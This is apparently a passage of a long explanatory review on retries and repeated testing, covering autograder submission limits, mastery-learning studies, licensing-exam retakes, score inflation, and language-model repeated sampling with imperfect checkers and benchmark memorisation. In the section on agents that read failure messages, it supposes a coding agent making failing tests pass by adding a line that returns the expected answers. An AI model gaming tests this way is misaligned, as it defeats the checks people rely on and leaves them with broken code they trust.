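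Pairs made an average of 4.6 submissions, down from 9.0 the year before, and the share of submissions that lowered the score fell from 8.5% to 2%. The earlier average may be somewhat inflated because it includes submissions made only to share code between partners. About a third of the students who answered a survey said they tested their own programs more, and a fifth mentioned stress. Twelve pairs stopped at 90 or 95% because they didn't want to risk lowering their score.

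The median mark fell only from 97% to 96%, but the mean fell from 92% to 82%. So most pairs did about as well as before and a minority did much worse. The penalties averaged only 1.5 points, which leaves most of the fall in the mean unexplained. Baniassad and colleagues guess that the old marks were too high and that the new ones better reflect students' real level. They may be right, but marks would also fall if students had lost a useful source of help and learned less. Only a separate test could tell these explanations apart.

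*Evaluation of Submission Limits and Regression Penalties to Improve Student Behavior* (2023) reports an experiment in a database course with an autograded midterm. Students in one class were randomly assigned either a limit on submissions or a penalty for lowering their score. Both rules reduced trial and error, by up to 85%, and students preferred the limit. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two rules fair, but the comparison with unlimited tries had to use another class from a different semester.

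### Sampling a model many times

A developer can have a language model attempt the same problem 100 times and let a checker choose the answer. In plain repeated sampling, the model's weights don't change, and each attempt starts from the same prompt with no access to the others. As with the die, the chance of success is therefore the same after 99 failures as on the first attempt.

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries. To estimate it, researchers usually draw more than k samples per problem and calculate the share of all possible groups of k that contain a right answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard formula as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of samples, c is the number that are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of ten samples are right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Researchers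 then average these estimates over all problems. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that pass@k shows how readily a model finds a right answer when k is small, and how many problems it can solve at all when k is large.

A success rate averaged across problems can overstate how much retries help. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 mathematics problems, which it solves 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples per problem would solve 96% of them. Ten samples actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

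By those figures, the model solves 27% of the problems on the first sample, but an average of only about 7% of the remaining ones on each of the next nine, even though its ability doesn't change between samples. The success rate of Kortemeyer's students was much steadier after their first tries. Perhaps their problems were more alike in difficulty, or the students gave up early on the hopeless ones, or they learned a little between tries.

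A second model may not help much with the problems that the first can't solve. Iyengar found that Llama's success rates on individual problems correlated at 0.80 with Gemma-7B's, so the two models mostly failed on the same problems.

Repeated sampling can still be very useful to someone who only needs the answer. But the improvement comes from the model and the checker together, and the user has to repeat the sampling and checking for every new question. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) notes that this distinguishes searching from training, in which developers use the accepted answers to change the model itself.

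### How an incomplete checker limits the gain

Given enough samples, Llama produced at least one right answer for 98% of Iyengar's mathematics problems. But choosing its most frequent answer, a common method when there is no checker, gave the right result only about 43% of the time.

A unit-test suite does better than a vote, but it sometimes passes wrong programs. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and the checker passes every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. Then the share of passing answers that are right is p/(p + f(1 − p)). Iyengar shows that if the system submits a passing answer at random, more sampling can't raise its success rate above this share, because extra samples make it more likely that some answer passes but don't make a passing answer more likely to be right.

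The table applies this formula to a checker that passes one wrong answer in ten and compares it with a sound checker, which passes none.

| Samples | Model right 30% of the time, sound checker | Same model, incomplete checker | Model right 5% of the time, sound checker | Same model, incomplete checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| No limit | 100% | 81% | 100% | 34% |

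The weaker model loses far more, because most of its answers are wrong and a tenth of the wrong ones pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programs. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They checked the solutions with HumanEval's original tests, then ran those that passed on a much larger set to see which were really correct.

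The weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often than the stronger models' were. For some models, even unlimited resampling could not match a single try by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. The models are now two years old, but the limit applies to any model that makes mistakes the checker misses.

A stronger model doesn't make the checker more reliable, either. Iyengar found on three sets of programming problems that a wrong program is more likely to pass if a stronger model wrote it. Stronger models still do better overall because they write fewer wrong programs.

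Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many tries are worth making if a false pass does harm, such as a bug that reaches customers. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted between 0 and 8 for each false pass. Even with free computing, the best number of tries was often below ten. With a weak model and harmful bugs, it could be zero, meaning the user is better off not using the model. The first few tries solve most of the easy problems, leaving mainly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

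*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this for mathematical answers. Suppose the checker passes 2% of wrong answers. If one in five answers to a problem passes, about 8% of the passing ones are false. If one in 20 passes, 39% are false. If one in 50 passes, all the passing answers could be false, since wrong answers alone would produce that many passes. When human experts re-marked a sample of passing answers, they found more false ones on problems that had needed more tries.

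Checking an answer again doesn't necessarily catch a mistake. Some systems use other language models as judges, and Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among those judges would accept such answers nearly every time.

### An agent that reads the failure message

After a failed test, a coding agent normally revises its work rather than starting afresh. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish resampling from methods that criticise and revise a single solution, though many systems combine the two. An agent that revises can use its earlier draft and the error message, so its chance of passing can rise from one try to the next.

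How much it can rise depends on what the message contains. In Lubarda and colleagues' course, students had to write a function that finds the largest sum of two neighbouring numbers in a list. One student's program passed the tests on lists of one and two numbers but failed those on longer lists. A student or agent who reads that result knows to look at how the program handles longer lists. They would learn much less from the single word "incorrect".

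An agent's improvement may last only until the job ends. Unless someone saves its notes or trains the model on the results, it will start the next problem of the same kind with the same chance of success as before. A student who has understood the mistake, by contrast, can avoid it next time.

Even within one job, a rising chance of passing doesn't guarantee a better program. The agent could make the two failing lists pass by correcting the loop so that the function works on lists of any length, or by adding a line that returns the expected answer for those two lists.

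## What mastery courses teach beyond their own tests

Students in a mastery course retake quizzes until they pass, so high quiz scores are expected. To find out whether they have learned more than other students, a researcher needs a test that the course didn't drill them on. The autograder studies lacked such a test, but education researchers have made this comparison since the 1970s, usually by giving a mastery class and an ordinary class the same final exam.

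Studies of mastery courses report the result as an *effect size*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. With an effect size of 1.0, the average mastery student does better than 84% of the comparison group, compared with 69% at 0.5 and 50% at zero.

### Results on final exams

Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns (1990) collected 108 of these comparisons in *Effectiveness of Mastery Learning Programs*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). The average effect size was 0.52 across the 103 that reported exam results. Mastery students did better in 96 of the 103, and the difference was statistically significant in 67 of those, according to Gutmann (2019) in *Tools for Underprepared Students in Engineering Physics*.

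Kulik and colleagues measured achievement by final exams. Scores on the formative tests would have favoured the mastery students, who could retake them. Slavin also rejected studies that measured only course grades, since the mastery method lets students raise their grades by retaking tests.

A final exam can also closely match what a course drilled, especially if the teacher or the researcher wrote it. Kulik and colleagues found larger effects on these locally made exams than on standardized tests, which publishers write for many schools. So mastery students may have less of an advantage on tests written without their course in mind. But the studies that used standardized tests may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as the students' ages. Studies that gave both kinds of test to the same students allow a better comparison.

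### The same students on two tests

Anderson, Scott and Hutlock (1976) compared two schools in Lorain, Ohio, for a year. One taught mathematics in grades 1 to 6 by mastery learning, and a class moved on only after every student had passed the unit's formative test. They matched each student with one of similar ability in the other school. According to Slavin, the mastery students did much better on a test that the project director had written (an effect size of 0.64), but about the same on the California Achievement Test, a standardized test (0.04). On the standardized test, they were slightly ahead on computation (0.17) and slightly behind on concepts (−0.12).

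The researchers had tried to make their own test fair by asking teachers in the ordinary school to mark any objectives they hadn't taught, then removing those. But the list started from what the mastery school taught, so the test had no questions on anything that only the ordinary school taught.

In Taylor's (1973) study of ninth-grade algebra, students received a test of "minimal essential skills" at the start of the semester and learned that they needed 80% on a parallel form to pass the course. Three weeks before the end, they took another form, and those who fell short spent the remaining time on remedial work and retests. The students averaged 87.3% on the essential skills, compared with 55.4% in the same schools the year before. They also did better on questions the researcher wrote about related skills beyond the essentials, scoring 44.6% compared with 29.2%.

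A standardized algebra test gave a different result. Taylor's students were ahead of the previous year's by 0.47 on the items that covered the essentials, but behind by 0.25 on the rest. The essentials made up only about 30% of the items, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel over the whole test. Taylor's course had only one round of correctives per semester, so Slavin doesn't count it as true mastery learning, and other things may have changed between the two years. Still, it is a clear case of students improving on the material a visible test covered while getting worse at the material it left out.

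### Coverage against mastery

Slavin's 1987 review covered 17 studies of mastery learning in elementary and secondary schools. Each lasted at least four weeks, had at least two classes in both the mastery and control groups, and gave evidence that the groups started out equal or allowed a correction for the difference. Seven studies gave both groups the same teaching time and used standardized tests. Their median effect size was 0.04, and none found a statistically significant gain. The largest effect size, 0.25, came from a Chicago reading program whose teachers had volunteered or been chosen by their principals, so they may have been better teachers to begin with.

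Slavin attributes this to the class time that correctives take up. Suppose an ordinary class covers ten topics and its students learn 60% of each, while a mastery class covers only seven of them and its students learn 85% of each. On an exam about those seven, the mastery class scores 85% and the ordinary class 60%. On an exam about all ten, the mastery class scores 59.5%, almost the same as the ordinary class. A researcher who writes the exam from the mastery class's objectives will see a large gain but overlook the three topics that class didn't cover.

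A defender of mastery learning can rightly object that standardized tests are insensitive to its gains. If only 30% of a test's items match what a course taught, even a large improvement on those items will barely raise the total score. But a poor match alone would leave mastery students doing about as well as others on the items outside their course, while Slavin's account, that they gave up coverage, predicts they would do worse. Taylor's −0.25 supports Slavin, as does the small deficit on concepts in Ohio, though much more weakly.

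The ideal experiment would give both groups the same materials and hours, let teachers set their own pace, and test everything the fastest class covered. Slavin knew of no such study. He also wrote that the seven standardized-test studies have peculiarities that keep them from proving the method fails. Several took place in poor city schools where teachers may not have followed the method closely.

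### The cost in teaching time

In 1984 Bloom claimed that mastery learning had an effect size of 1.0 when teachers did it well, and predicted that forms of it would reach 2.0. For comparison, one review had put the effect size of individual tutoring by adults at 0.62. Slavin traced Bloom's figures to short experiments by doctoral students at the University of Chicago. The mastery classes in these experiments did corrective work outside normal lessons, which gave them 20 to 33% more teaching time than the comparison classes.

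Arlin and Webster (1983) measured the extra time that mastery learning takes. Students spent four days on a unit about sailing, with a test on each chapter. In the mastery group, anyone who scored below 80% got individual tutoring outside class. The other group took the same tests once and had no tutoring. On the daily tests, the mastery students got about twice as many questions right, an effect size of more than 3.0, but they also spent more than twice as long learning the material.

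Four days after the last lesson, the effect had fallen to 0.70. The mastery students still remembered more in total than the others, but far less for each hour they had spent (an effect of −1.17). Students who have just been tutored on the points they missed will do very well on a test of them, so the daily scores are a poor guide to what they will know the following week.

Extra time can't explain all of these effects, however. In the longer school studies that Slavin reviewed, it rarely exceeded a quarter of the original teaching time. The median effect on researchers' own tests was 0.31 where mastery classes had extra time and 0.26 where they didn't. In one study, the mastery classes spent 25 days on a unit that the others finished in 20 or 21, and still scored slightly lower. So time may explain most of the very large effects in the short experiments, but hardly the modest ones found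 over a term or a year.

Bloom and other supporters also argued that the extra time students need would shrink, because students who have mastered one unit need less help with the next. A few experiments with three successive one-hour units found this decrease. But Arlin found that the gap between fast and slow students grew over four years of a real program. The slowest quarter took 2.5 times as long as the fastest quarter to reach mastery in first grade, and 4.2 times as long by fourth grade.

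### Narrow objectives

Even if mastery learning mainly narrows what students learn, that may be what a school wants. Slavin gives the example of a course on the American Civil War, where some teachers might focus on the battles and others on the economics. A panel of experts could choose a small set of things every student should understand, and mastery learning could ensure that nearly all students understood them. Slavin grants that the evidence could support this weaker case for mastery learning. In the eight equal-time studies that tested students on set objectives at the end of teaching, all but one of the effects were positive, and the median effect was 0.26. But it isn't clear how far the comparison teachers were trying to teach the same objectives, and the case assumes that whatever students missed was worth less than the chosen objectives.

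*Teaching Software Construction at Scale with Mastery Learning* (Baniassad, Campbell and colleagues) describes a University of British Columbia course where narrowing the focus made sense, because later courses had to reteach the basics of object-oriented programming even to students who had done well on the advanced parts of the final exam. With ordinary marking, a student can get half the points without knowing the fundamental half of the course.

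The instructors divided the material into 23 topics and made 14 of them compulsory. About 450 students took five-minute written or spoken quizzes and could retake the compulsory ones as often as they needed. Each written quiz had four versions. Afterwards, students saw which ideas they had understood and which they still had to study, but they did not see the marked questions. Passing late earned half a point instead of a full one.

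Students showed a better grasp of both the basic and the advanced material on midterm and final exams with questions similar to the previous semester's. The written quizzes were multiple choice but the exams weren't, which makes it less likely that students had merely learned the quizzes. But the course also introduced video lectures that semester, and Baniassad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the two changes.

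The objectives of a mastery course can also go beyond simple drills. Slavin's review includes an experiment by Zemira Mevarech (1980) with eight algebra classes. Where teachers emphasised step-by-step procedures, mastery learning had an effect of 0.30 on routine items and 0.77 on items that required more thought. Where they emphasised problem solving, the effects were 0.66 and 0.90. These effects are unusually large, and the study was small. Gutmann reports that Kulik and colleagues found their largest effects in social science courses and concluded that the method suits analysis better than basic skills.

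### How long the gains last

The two reviews' conclusions differ most on memory. In Slavin's five studies with a delayed test, the median effect was practically zero. In one, a gain of 0.39 after a six-week unit on human physiology had disappeared four weeks later. The main exception was the Ohio study, where an effect of 0.49 remained on a test of the original objectives three months later.

Kulik and colleagues replied with 11 studies in which students took a follow-up exam, typically many weeks after the course. The average effect on these exams was 0.71, higher than on the final exams. They had also re-examined the studies in earlier reviews, including Slavin's, and still found a clear overall benefit.

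Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of studies. Of the 108 that Kulik and colleagues analysed, 72 were of college courses that used Keller's plan, while Slavin's review covered only whole-class teaching in schools. A college student who passes unit after unit at a high standard may well remember more than a ten-year-old whose class spends one lesson a week on correctives. Follow-up exams show that students retained what the course taught, but not that they learned anything outside it, so Slavin's point about coverage remains unanswered.

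Kulik and colleagues also argued that effects vary widely around the average from program to program. From the pattern across studies, they predicted larger effects for courses with a high pass mark, such as 90 or 100%. They also found larger effects where the teacher set the pace.

Evidence for Learning's *Mastery learning*, an Australian guide for schools, takes a similar view. It rates the method at five additional months of progress per year, and says that a pass mark of 80 to 90% is important and that self-paced work is much less effective. The rating is based on 80 studies, which the guide describes as limited evidence because many didn't assign students at random and few are recent. The gain also differs by school level, at eight months in primary schools and three in secondary schools.

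Courses that set a high pass mark probably differ from others in many ways, including how seriously their teachers take the method. Isolating the effect of the pass mark requires varying it at random.

### A randomized test of the pass mark

ALEKS is an online learning system, used mostly for mathematics and chemistry, that makes students master each topic before moving on to topics that depend on it. For each topic, a student gets a series of equally difficult problems. The student earns one point for a correct answer, or two if it directly follows another correct answer, and usually loses one for a wrong answer. Some topics require three points, which a student can earn with two correct answers in a row, and others require five, which takes at least three correct answers.

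From April 2023, the company behind ALEKS randomly assigned the lower requirement to 5% of the topics that students started and the higher one to another 5%. Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues report the results in *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*. Later progress tests each included one extra, randomly chosen question. When it came from a topic the student had already mastered, the answer showed whether the student still knew that topic. The experiment collected about 1.4 million such answers from some 806,000 students.

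The higher requirement made little difference. It raised the share of correct answers by slightly less than 3 percentage points in the first week and by less than 2 points after several weeks, when students got about 60% of these questions right. The difference was larger for students who had trouble with the topic from the start. Among those whose first answer was wrong, it peaked at more than 4 points and then declined.

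| Student's first step on the topic | Steps to mastery, lower requirement | Steps to mastery, higher requirement | Correct later, lower requirement | Correct later, higher requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.3 | 5.1 | 67% | 68% |
| Wrong answer | 7.8 | 10.1 | 55% | 58% |
| Opened the explanation | 8.3 | 10.5 | 53% | 56% |

Even these small gains may be slightly overestimated, because the stricter rule filtered out a few of the weaker cases before the later question. Students mastered 78.9% of topics under the higher requirement and 80.9% under the lower one. The result agrees with a 1992 review of laboratory work that Matayoshi and colleagues cite, which estimated that the benefit of practising a mental task beyond the point of success disappears after about 38 days.

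The experiment compared two pass marks and had no group without one, so it can't show whether requiring mastery is better than letting everyone move on. It also doesn't directly test Kulik's claim about demanding 90% on a whole unit. The later questions covered the same topics that students had practised, so they measured memory rather than breadth. But the experiment does show that passing doesn't guarantee lasting knowledge, because all of these students had met the requirement and about four in ten answered wrongly a few weeks later.

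### Second-chance exams

Herman, Cai and colleagues note that full mastery courses are expensive to run. Some universities use a cheaper form, in which students take an exam and can then take another version, whose score replaces some or all of the first. The University of Illinois has studied this form in its engineering courses, where students can take short exams in a supervised computer room.

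*Frequent mastery testing with second-chance exams leads to enhanced student learning* (Morphew, Silva et al., 2020) examined a solid mechanics course that introduced more frequent tests with second chances. West (2024), a co-author, reports in the news post *Paper: learning gains from frequent computerized exams* that learning, as measured by an identical final exam, rose substantially, with improvements at both high and low grade levels. The frequent tests were on computers and the final was on paper, so the gain wasn't just familiarity with the software.

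This is better evidence than higher marks on the retaken exams would be. However, students weren't assigned to the two conditions at random. The study also combined extra tests with extra chances, so either could have produced the improvement. In another Illinois course, a preparatory physics class, Gutmann found that frequent quizzes with retakes raised midterm scores, but each additional quiz helped less than the one before.

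There is still very little controlled evidence from introductory computing. Gill, Asher and Carvalho (2026), in *Investigating the Efficacy of Mastery-Based Tests in Fostering Effective Self-Regulated Learning Behaviors*, recruited beginners online and gave them 15 minutes to learn some Python. One group then had 18 minutes to study as they liked. The other spent eight minutes on a test with feedback on each learning objective, then studied for ten. Both groups then took a ten-question final test.

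Only six people were left after dropouts. The four who had taken the first test scored 100, 100, 100 and 60%, and the two who hadn't scored 100 and 90%. According to the paper's abstract, the tested group scored higher, but its average was lower, at 90% against 95%. With so few people, neither average means much, and Gill and colleagues call the results preliminary. Some participants did say that the test showed them what to practise.

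### Mastery-style physics homework

Gutmann's thesis tests mastery-style homework more directly, in two laboratory trials with students from an electromagnetism course at Illinois. Each trial lasted up to about three hours and ended with the same ten-problem written test, marked out of 30 by graders who didn't know which group a student was in. Only one problem closely resembled the homework. Most of the others required students to combine skills they had practised separately or to explain the ideas behind them.

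In the first trial, Gutmann randomly assigned volunteers to three groups. The mastery group worked through sets of eight or nine questions and could watch a narrated solution to every problem after each attempt. Students who got more than one question wrong had to do a new version of the set. The single-try group had the same questions and videos but did each set only once. The control group went straight to the test.

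The mastery group averaged 18.4 points, the single-try group 16.9 and the control group 4.1. The questions and videos together had a very large effect, and requiring students to try again had little detectable further effect. The exception was the problem that closely resembled the homework, which the mastery group got 86% right and the single-try group 62%. Even the small overall difference may overstate the benefit of retrying, because 7 of the 24 students in the mastery group left before finishing, and they may have been the slower ones.

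The second trial compared mastery homework with the kind most physics students do. The group doing the usual homework had unlimited tries at a single version of each problem and found out immediately whether an answer was right. They could use notes, talk to each other and ask the graduate students in the room, but had no solution videos. The mastery group had the videos and a new version after each failed attempt, and had to get every question in a set right.

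Both groups took about the same time, but the mastery group averaged 16.0 points on the final test and the group with unlimited tries averaged 9.7. Many students with unlimited tries resorted to trial and error, and one made 93 attempts at one question. Their group's average was still well above the control group's 4.1 in the first trial, which suggests that even this kind of practice taught them something, though the two trials used different students.

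The result answers one of Slavin's objections, since the mastery group had no more time. It doesn't show which part of the package helped, because the videos, new questions and strict pass mark were introduced together. The first trial offers a clue, because its single-try group had the videos but no retakes and scored 16.9, about as good as the second mastery group's 16.0.

The exercises worked less well when Gutmann introduced them in the preparatory physics course, where many students became frustrated. Volunteers who give up part of a weekend to prepare for an exam are probably more patient than students doing compulsory homework. More guidance and smaller sets of questions reduced the frustration and improved results. But Gutmann saw no substantial change in how many students continued successfully to the next physics course, which was the preparatory course's main purpose.

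### Which ingredients help

A mastery course usually combines frequent tests, feedback, correctives, a high pass mark and retakes. Some studies separate them, at least in part.

Tests and feedback seem to account for a good share of the benefit. In an experiment that Slavin describes, Long, Okey and Yeany (1978) randomly assigned eighth-grade students to three kinds of earth science class. The teacher-directed classes had a short test every two lessons, followed by assigned remedial work, a second test and, if necessary, individual tutoring. The self-directed classes had the same first test and remedial materials, but students decided what to do with the results. The remaining classes had no such tests.

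After five weeks, the teacher-directed classes were 0.43 ahead of the untested classes but only 0.19 ahead of the self-directed ones, so more than half of the gain came from giving students tests, results and materials. Twelve weeks later, both advantages had practically disappeared. Slavin also reports that an earlier meta-analysis by Kulik and colleagues found effects almost twice as large when the comparison classes had fewer tests than the mastery classes.

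Slavin and Nancy Karweit tested how much ordinary correctives add to quizzes alone, in a study of 25 ninth-grade mathematics teachers in Philadelphia. All the classes used the same books and weekly quizzes, but only the mastery classes had correctives for students who scored below 80%. After 26 weeks, the difference between the two groups on a standardized test was 0.02.

Better correctives may help students learn more beyond the course's own tests. Dolan and Kellam (1987) compared two versions of mastery learning in first-grade classes in Baltimore. Both used the same cycle of teaching, testing, correctives and retesting, but teachers in the enhanced version also had 32 hours of training, regular support and well-prepared corrective activities. Students in the enhanced version gained 0.39 more on standardized reading tests, which is more than most studies found for mastery learning. Retakes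 can't explain the difference, since both groups had them. But the training and support may also have improved the teaching in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the correctives.

The evidence for a high pass mark is mixed. Kulik and colleagues and the Australian guide both link high pass marks to better results, but in the randomized comparison in ALEKS, a stricter pass mark helped only slightly, and mainly benefited struggling students.

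The main use of a retake may be to make students do the corrective work. In a 15-week experiment in chemistry and physics classes, Dunkelberger and Heikkinen (1984) gave all students the same tests and access to the same corrective activities in a free period. Only the mastery students had to reach 80% before going on, with several chances to do so, and they used the activities much more. More than four months later, they were still ahead by 0.26. In Gutmann's first trial, by contrast, students with an exam coming up watched the solution videos carefully whether or not they faced another try, and the retake made little difference.

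## The same questions or fresh ones

A student who has retaken a subtraction quiz five times may know that 52 − 27 is 25 without being able to work out 63 − 38. That student knows an *item*, which is one question and its answer. A student who can subtract any two-digit number from another knows the *class* of problems it belongs to. Both students pass if the retake repeats the old questions, but only the second can answer new ones of the same kind.

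A class of problems can be narrow or wide. A student may be able to solve any subtraction problem set out in columns but not a word problem about change from a shop. Success on problems that differ from the practised ones is called *transfer*, and a fresh test measures transfer only to the kinds of problem it contains.

### What makes two forms comparable

A lower score on new questions is a sign of item knowledge only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones. In *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"*, a 2020 chapter from the National Academy of Education, a basic question about any score is whether the student would have received the same score on a different form of the test.

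Test makers write both forms to the same plan, with the same number of questions on each topic, and then correct for any difference in difficulty. They can measure that difference by giving each form to a random half of a group. If one half averages 72% on form A and the other averages 68% on form B, B is about four points harder, since random halves should be about equally able. Suppose a student who has practised on form A scores 90% on it and 70% on B. About four of the 20 points come from B's difficulty, and the other 16 could come from knowing form A's questions or from luck.

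If the two groups aren't random halves, both forms can include some of the same questions. Scores on the shared questions show which group is more able, so any difference that remains after allowing for ability must come from the other questions. This only works if neither group has seen the shared questions before.

### Practising on varied questions

In *Retrieving and applying knowledge to different examples promotes transfer of learning*, Butler, Black-Maier and colleagues (2017) had participants watch clips from a geology lecture and answer questions that required applying its concepts. For each concept, participants got either the same question three times or three different questions. In all four experiments, those who had practised on different questions did better on new application questions two days later.

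Both groups answered three questions per concept, so the advantage didn't come from extra practice. The result isolates the effect of new questions, whereas Gutmann's physics trial combined them with solution videos and a strict pass mark. But the geology participants had a fixed number of questions and didn't have to reach a pass mark, so they had less reason than students with an autograder to try to get through without thinking.

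Repeated tests still teach more than the answers to their own questions. In Butler's *Repeated testing produces superior transfer of learning relative to repeated studying*, people read passages and then either reread them or took tests on them. A week later, those who took tests did better, including on new questions that required inferences. *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (2018), a meta-analysis, found that practice tests transfer best to a different test format, to application and inference questions, and to medical diagnoses. They transfer worst to material that students had read but not practised, to rearranged versions of the practised questions and answers, and to problems involving worked examples. So a student who retakes a quiz may get better at applying what it covers but gain little on the rest of the chapter.

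### Licensing candidates who get the same exam twice

Several studies found, surprisingly, that people who fail a professional exam gain almost no advantage from getting the same questions again rather than new ones. Tang and Schultz (2020), in *The Effect of Repeat Exposure to Simulation Based Items*, describe research from 2007 and 2009 by Raymond, Neustel and Anderson, who compared repeat candidates given an identical form with those given a parallel one. Both groups improved, and their gains were indistinguishable. Candidates given the identical form finished faster, which suggests they recognised some questions.

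*The Impact of Repeated Exposure to Items* (2015) measured the advantage of seeing the same questions again for 988 doctors who took the American family medicine exam twice in a year. Each doctor took one of two versions, assigned at random, and then the other, with 99 questions appearing on both. The doctors' estimated ability rose by 0.187 logits, enough to lift a candidate from 50% correct to nearly 55%. On the second attempt, they did only 0.029 logits better on the repeated questions than on the new ones, a difference of less than one percentage point. They went from wrong to right on about 15% of the repeated questions, but from right to wrong on about 11%. A few candidates who memorised questions and looked up the answers could still have gained much more than the average.

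*Repeat Testing Effects on Credentialing Exams* (Feinberg, Raymond and Haist, 2015) also found equal gains on identical and parallel forms. One explanation is that many candidates don't know which answers they got wrong, and someone confident in a wrong answer has no reason to look it up. When candidates in that study missed the same question twice, they chose the same wrong option 68% of the time. *Reinstatement Candidate Credentialing Exam Performance* (Babcock and Siegel, 2022) found nearly the same figure, 65.7%, among medical imaging workers who had let their certificates lapse and retook the exam a median of 9.8 years later.

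Both papers compare these figures with the 33% expected if people picked at random among three wrong options. That baseline is too low, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. If 70% of the people who miss a question choose the same option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two unrelated wrong answers will match about 54% of the time. Lasting misconceptions probably explain some of the repetition, but less than the comparison with 33% suggests.

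Tang and Schultz studied a licensing exam with long simulated work problems, which candidates might remember more easily. Among 16,133 people who met at least one simulation again, estimated ability rose slightly more on repeated simulations than on new ones. The gains were 0.25 against 0.20 for those who returned at the next opportunity, and 0.48 against 0.39 for those who waited longest. Tang and Schultz argue that memory can't be the main cause, since memories fade and the gains grew with time. But candidates who remembered a simulation would have had more time to research it if they waited longer.

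Other studies found a clearer advantage for repeating the same questions. In *Does Retest Effect Impact Test Performance of Repeaters in Different Subgroups?*, Zhou and Cao (2020) report that on one licensing test, candidates who got the same form twice tended to gain more than those who got different forms. In *Retesting in selection*, Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007) combined 50 studies of cognitive ability tests, covering 134,436 participants. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations on average after practice, and by more with identical forms or coaching.

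Even a real rise can make a score less useful. *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests* (Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad, 2007) studied 941 candidates in a high-stakes selection process. Their retest scores depended more on memory and less on general ability than their first scores, and no longer predicted the outcome the test was meant to predict.

The small advantage on licensing exams is therefore weak evidence about a visible quiz in a mastery course. The exams are long, and candidates normally wait weeks or months to retake them, without learning which answers were wrong. A student with an autograder sees the failures at once and can try the same ten questions again a minute later. Tang and Schultz cite one study of classroom tests, by Joncas and colleagues, who warned that reusing a question several times within a short period may harm the quality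 of the exam.

### A school district changes its test

Teachers can also prepare a whole class for a particular test. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) examines this in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district published its schools' scores, and teachers felt pressure to raise them. It used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and switched to another with a similar format in 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

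The table gives the median school's score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade, when the district held its tests, and each 0.1 is about a month of school.

| | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, old test in its last year | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| 1987, new test in its first year | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990, new test in its fourth year | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990, old test again | 3.8 | 3.4 |

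Published mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year when the test changed and recovered within four years. But pupils who took the old test in 1990 scored about four months below those of 1986, whose teachers had been preparing them for it. After Koretz and colleagues adjusted for the old test's easier national norms, the median school scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one, and one school scored more than three years lower.

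About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on the new test and the 51st on the old one. In reading, the difference was only four points, and scores had never recovered from the change of test, so the evidence of inflation is weaker.

The pupils may not have tried as hard on a test that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave 136 pupils a parallel form of the new mathematics test a few weeks after the official one. Their median score was at the 78th percentile both times, so a lack of effort probably doesn't explain the other gaps.

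The old and new tests may also have covered somewhat different mathematics. Koretz and colleagues therefore wrote a third test with the same content as the new one, but included open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. They corrected for its difficulty using pupils in two other districts. Pupils in the studied district still scored 15 percentile points lower on the third test in mathematics and seven points lower in reading.

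The parallel form also shows how little a new set of questions can reveal. If pupils had memorised particular questions, their scores should have been lower on this form, but the scores didn't fall. Teachers seem to have prepared pupils for the test's format and its kinds of question, so new questions built to the same plan were no harder. The gap appeared only when the format or the choice of content changed. Koretz and colleagues caution, however, that the effect of extra practice could have offset a small loss from unfamiliar questions.

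*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique from the Nonpartisan Education website, objects that the case for score inflation relies heavily on this one study of an unidentified district with unidentified tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality to get the district to take part, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared being identified. The secrecy makes the result hard for others to check. The study also covered only one grade in one district, so it shows that large inflation can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

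### Models that have seen the questions

Researchers can test whether a language model has memorised a public benchmark by writing a new version of each question, with different wording or numbers but the same reasoning. If the model scores much higher on the public questions than on the new versions, it has probably memorised some of the public ones.

Two projects from 2024 made comparisons between familiar and fresh questions well known. Both started from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics problems. GSM1k was a new set written in the same style. Some models did clearly worse on it than on GSM8K, but the leading ones did hardly any worse. GSM-Symbolic turned existing problems into templates so that researchers could change the names and numbers.

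The gap between originals and twins is hard to interpret if the twins aren't equally difficult. For example, *CoEval* (2026) trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions, then compared its scores on these and on 100 new questions with the scores of the same model without that training.

| | Public questions | New questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the public questions | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
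| Same model without that training | 62.5% | 53% | about 10 points |

The model did worse on the new questions even without the training, so they were probably harder. *CoEval* subtracts that gap from the trained model's gap and attributes the remaining 16 points to memorisation. The training also raised the score on the new questions from 53% to 74%, so the model learned more than the 200 answers.

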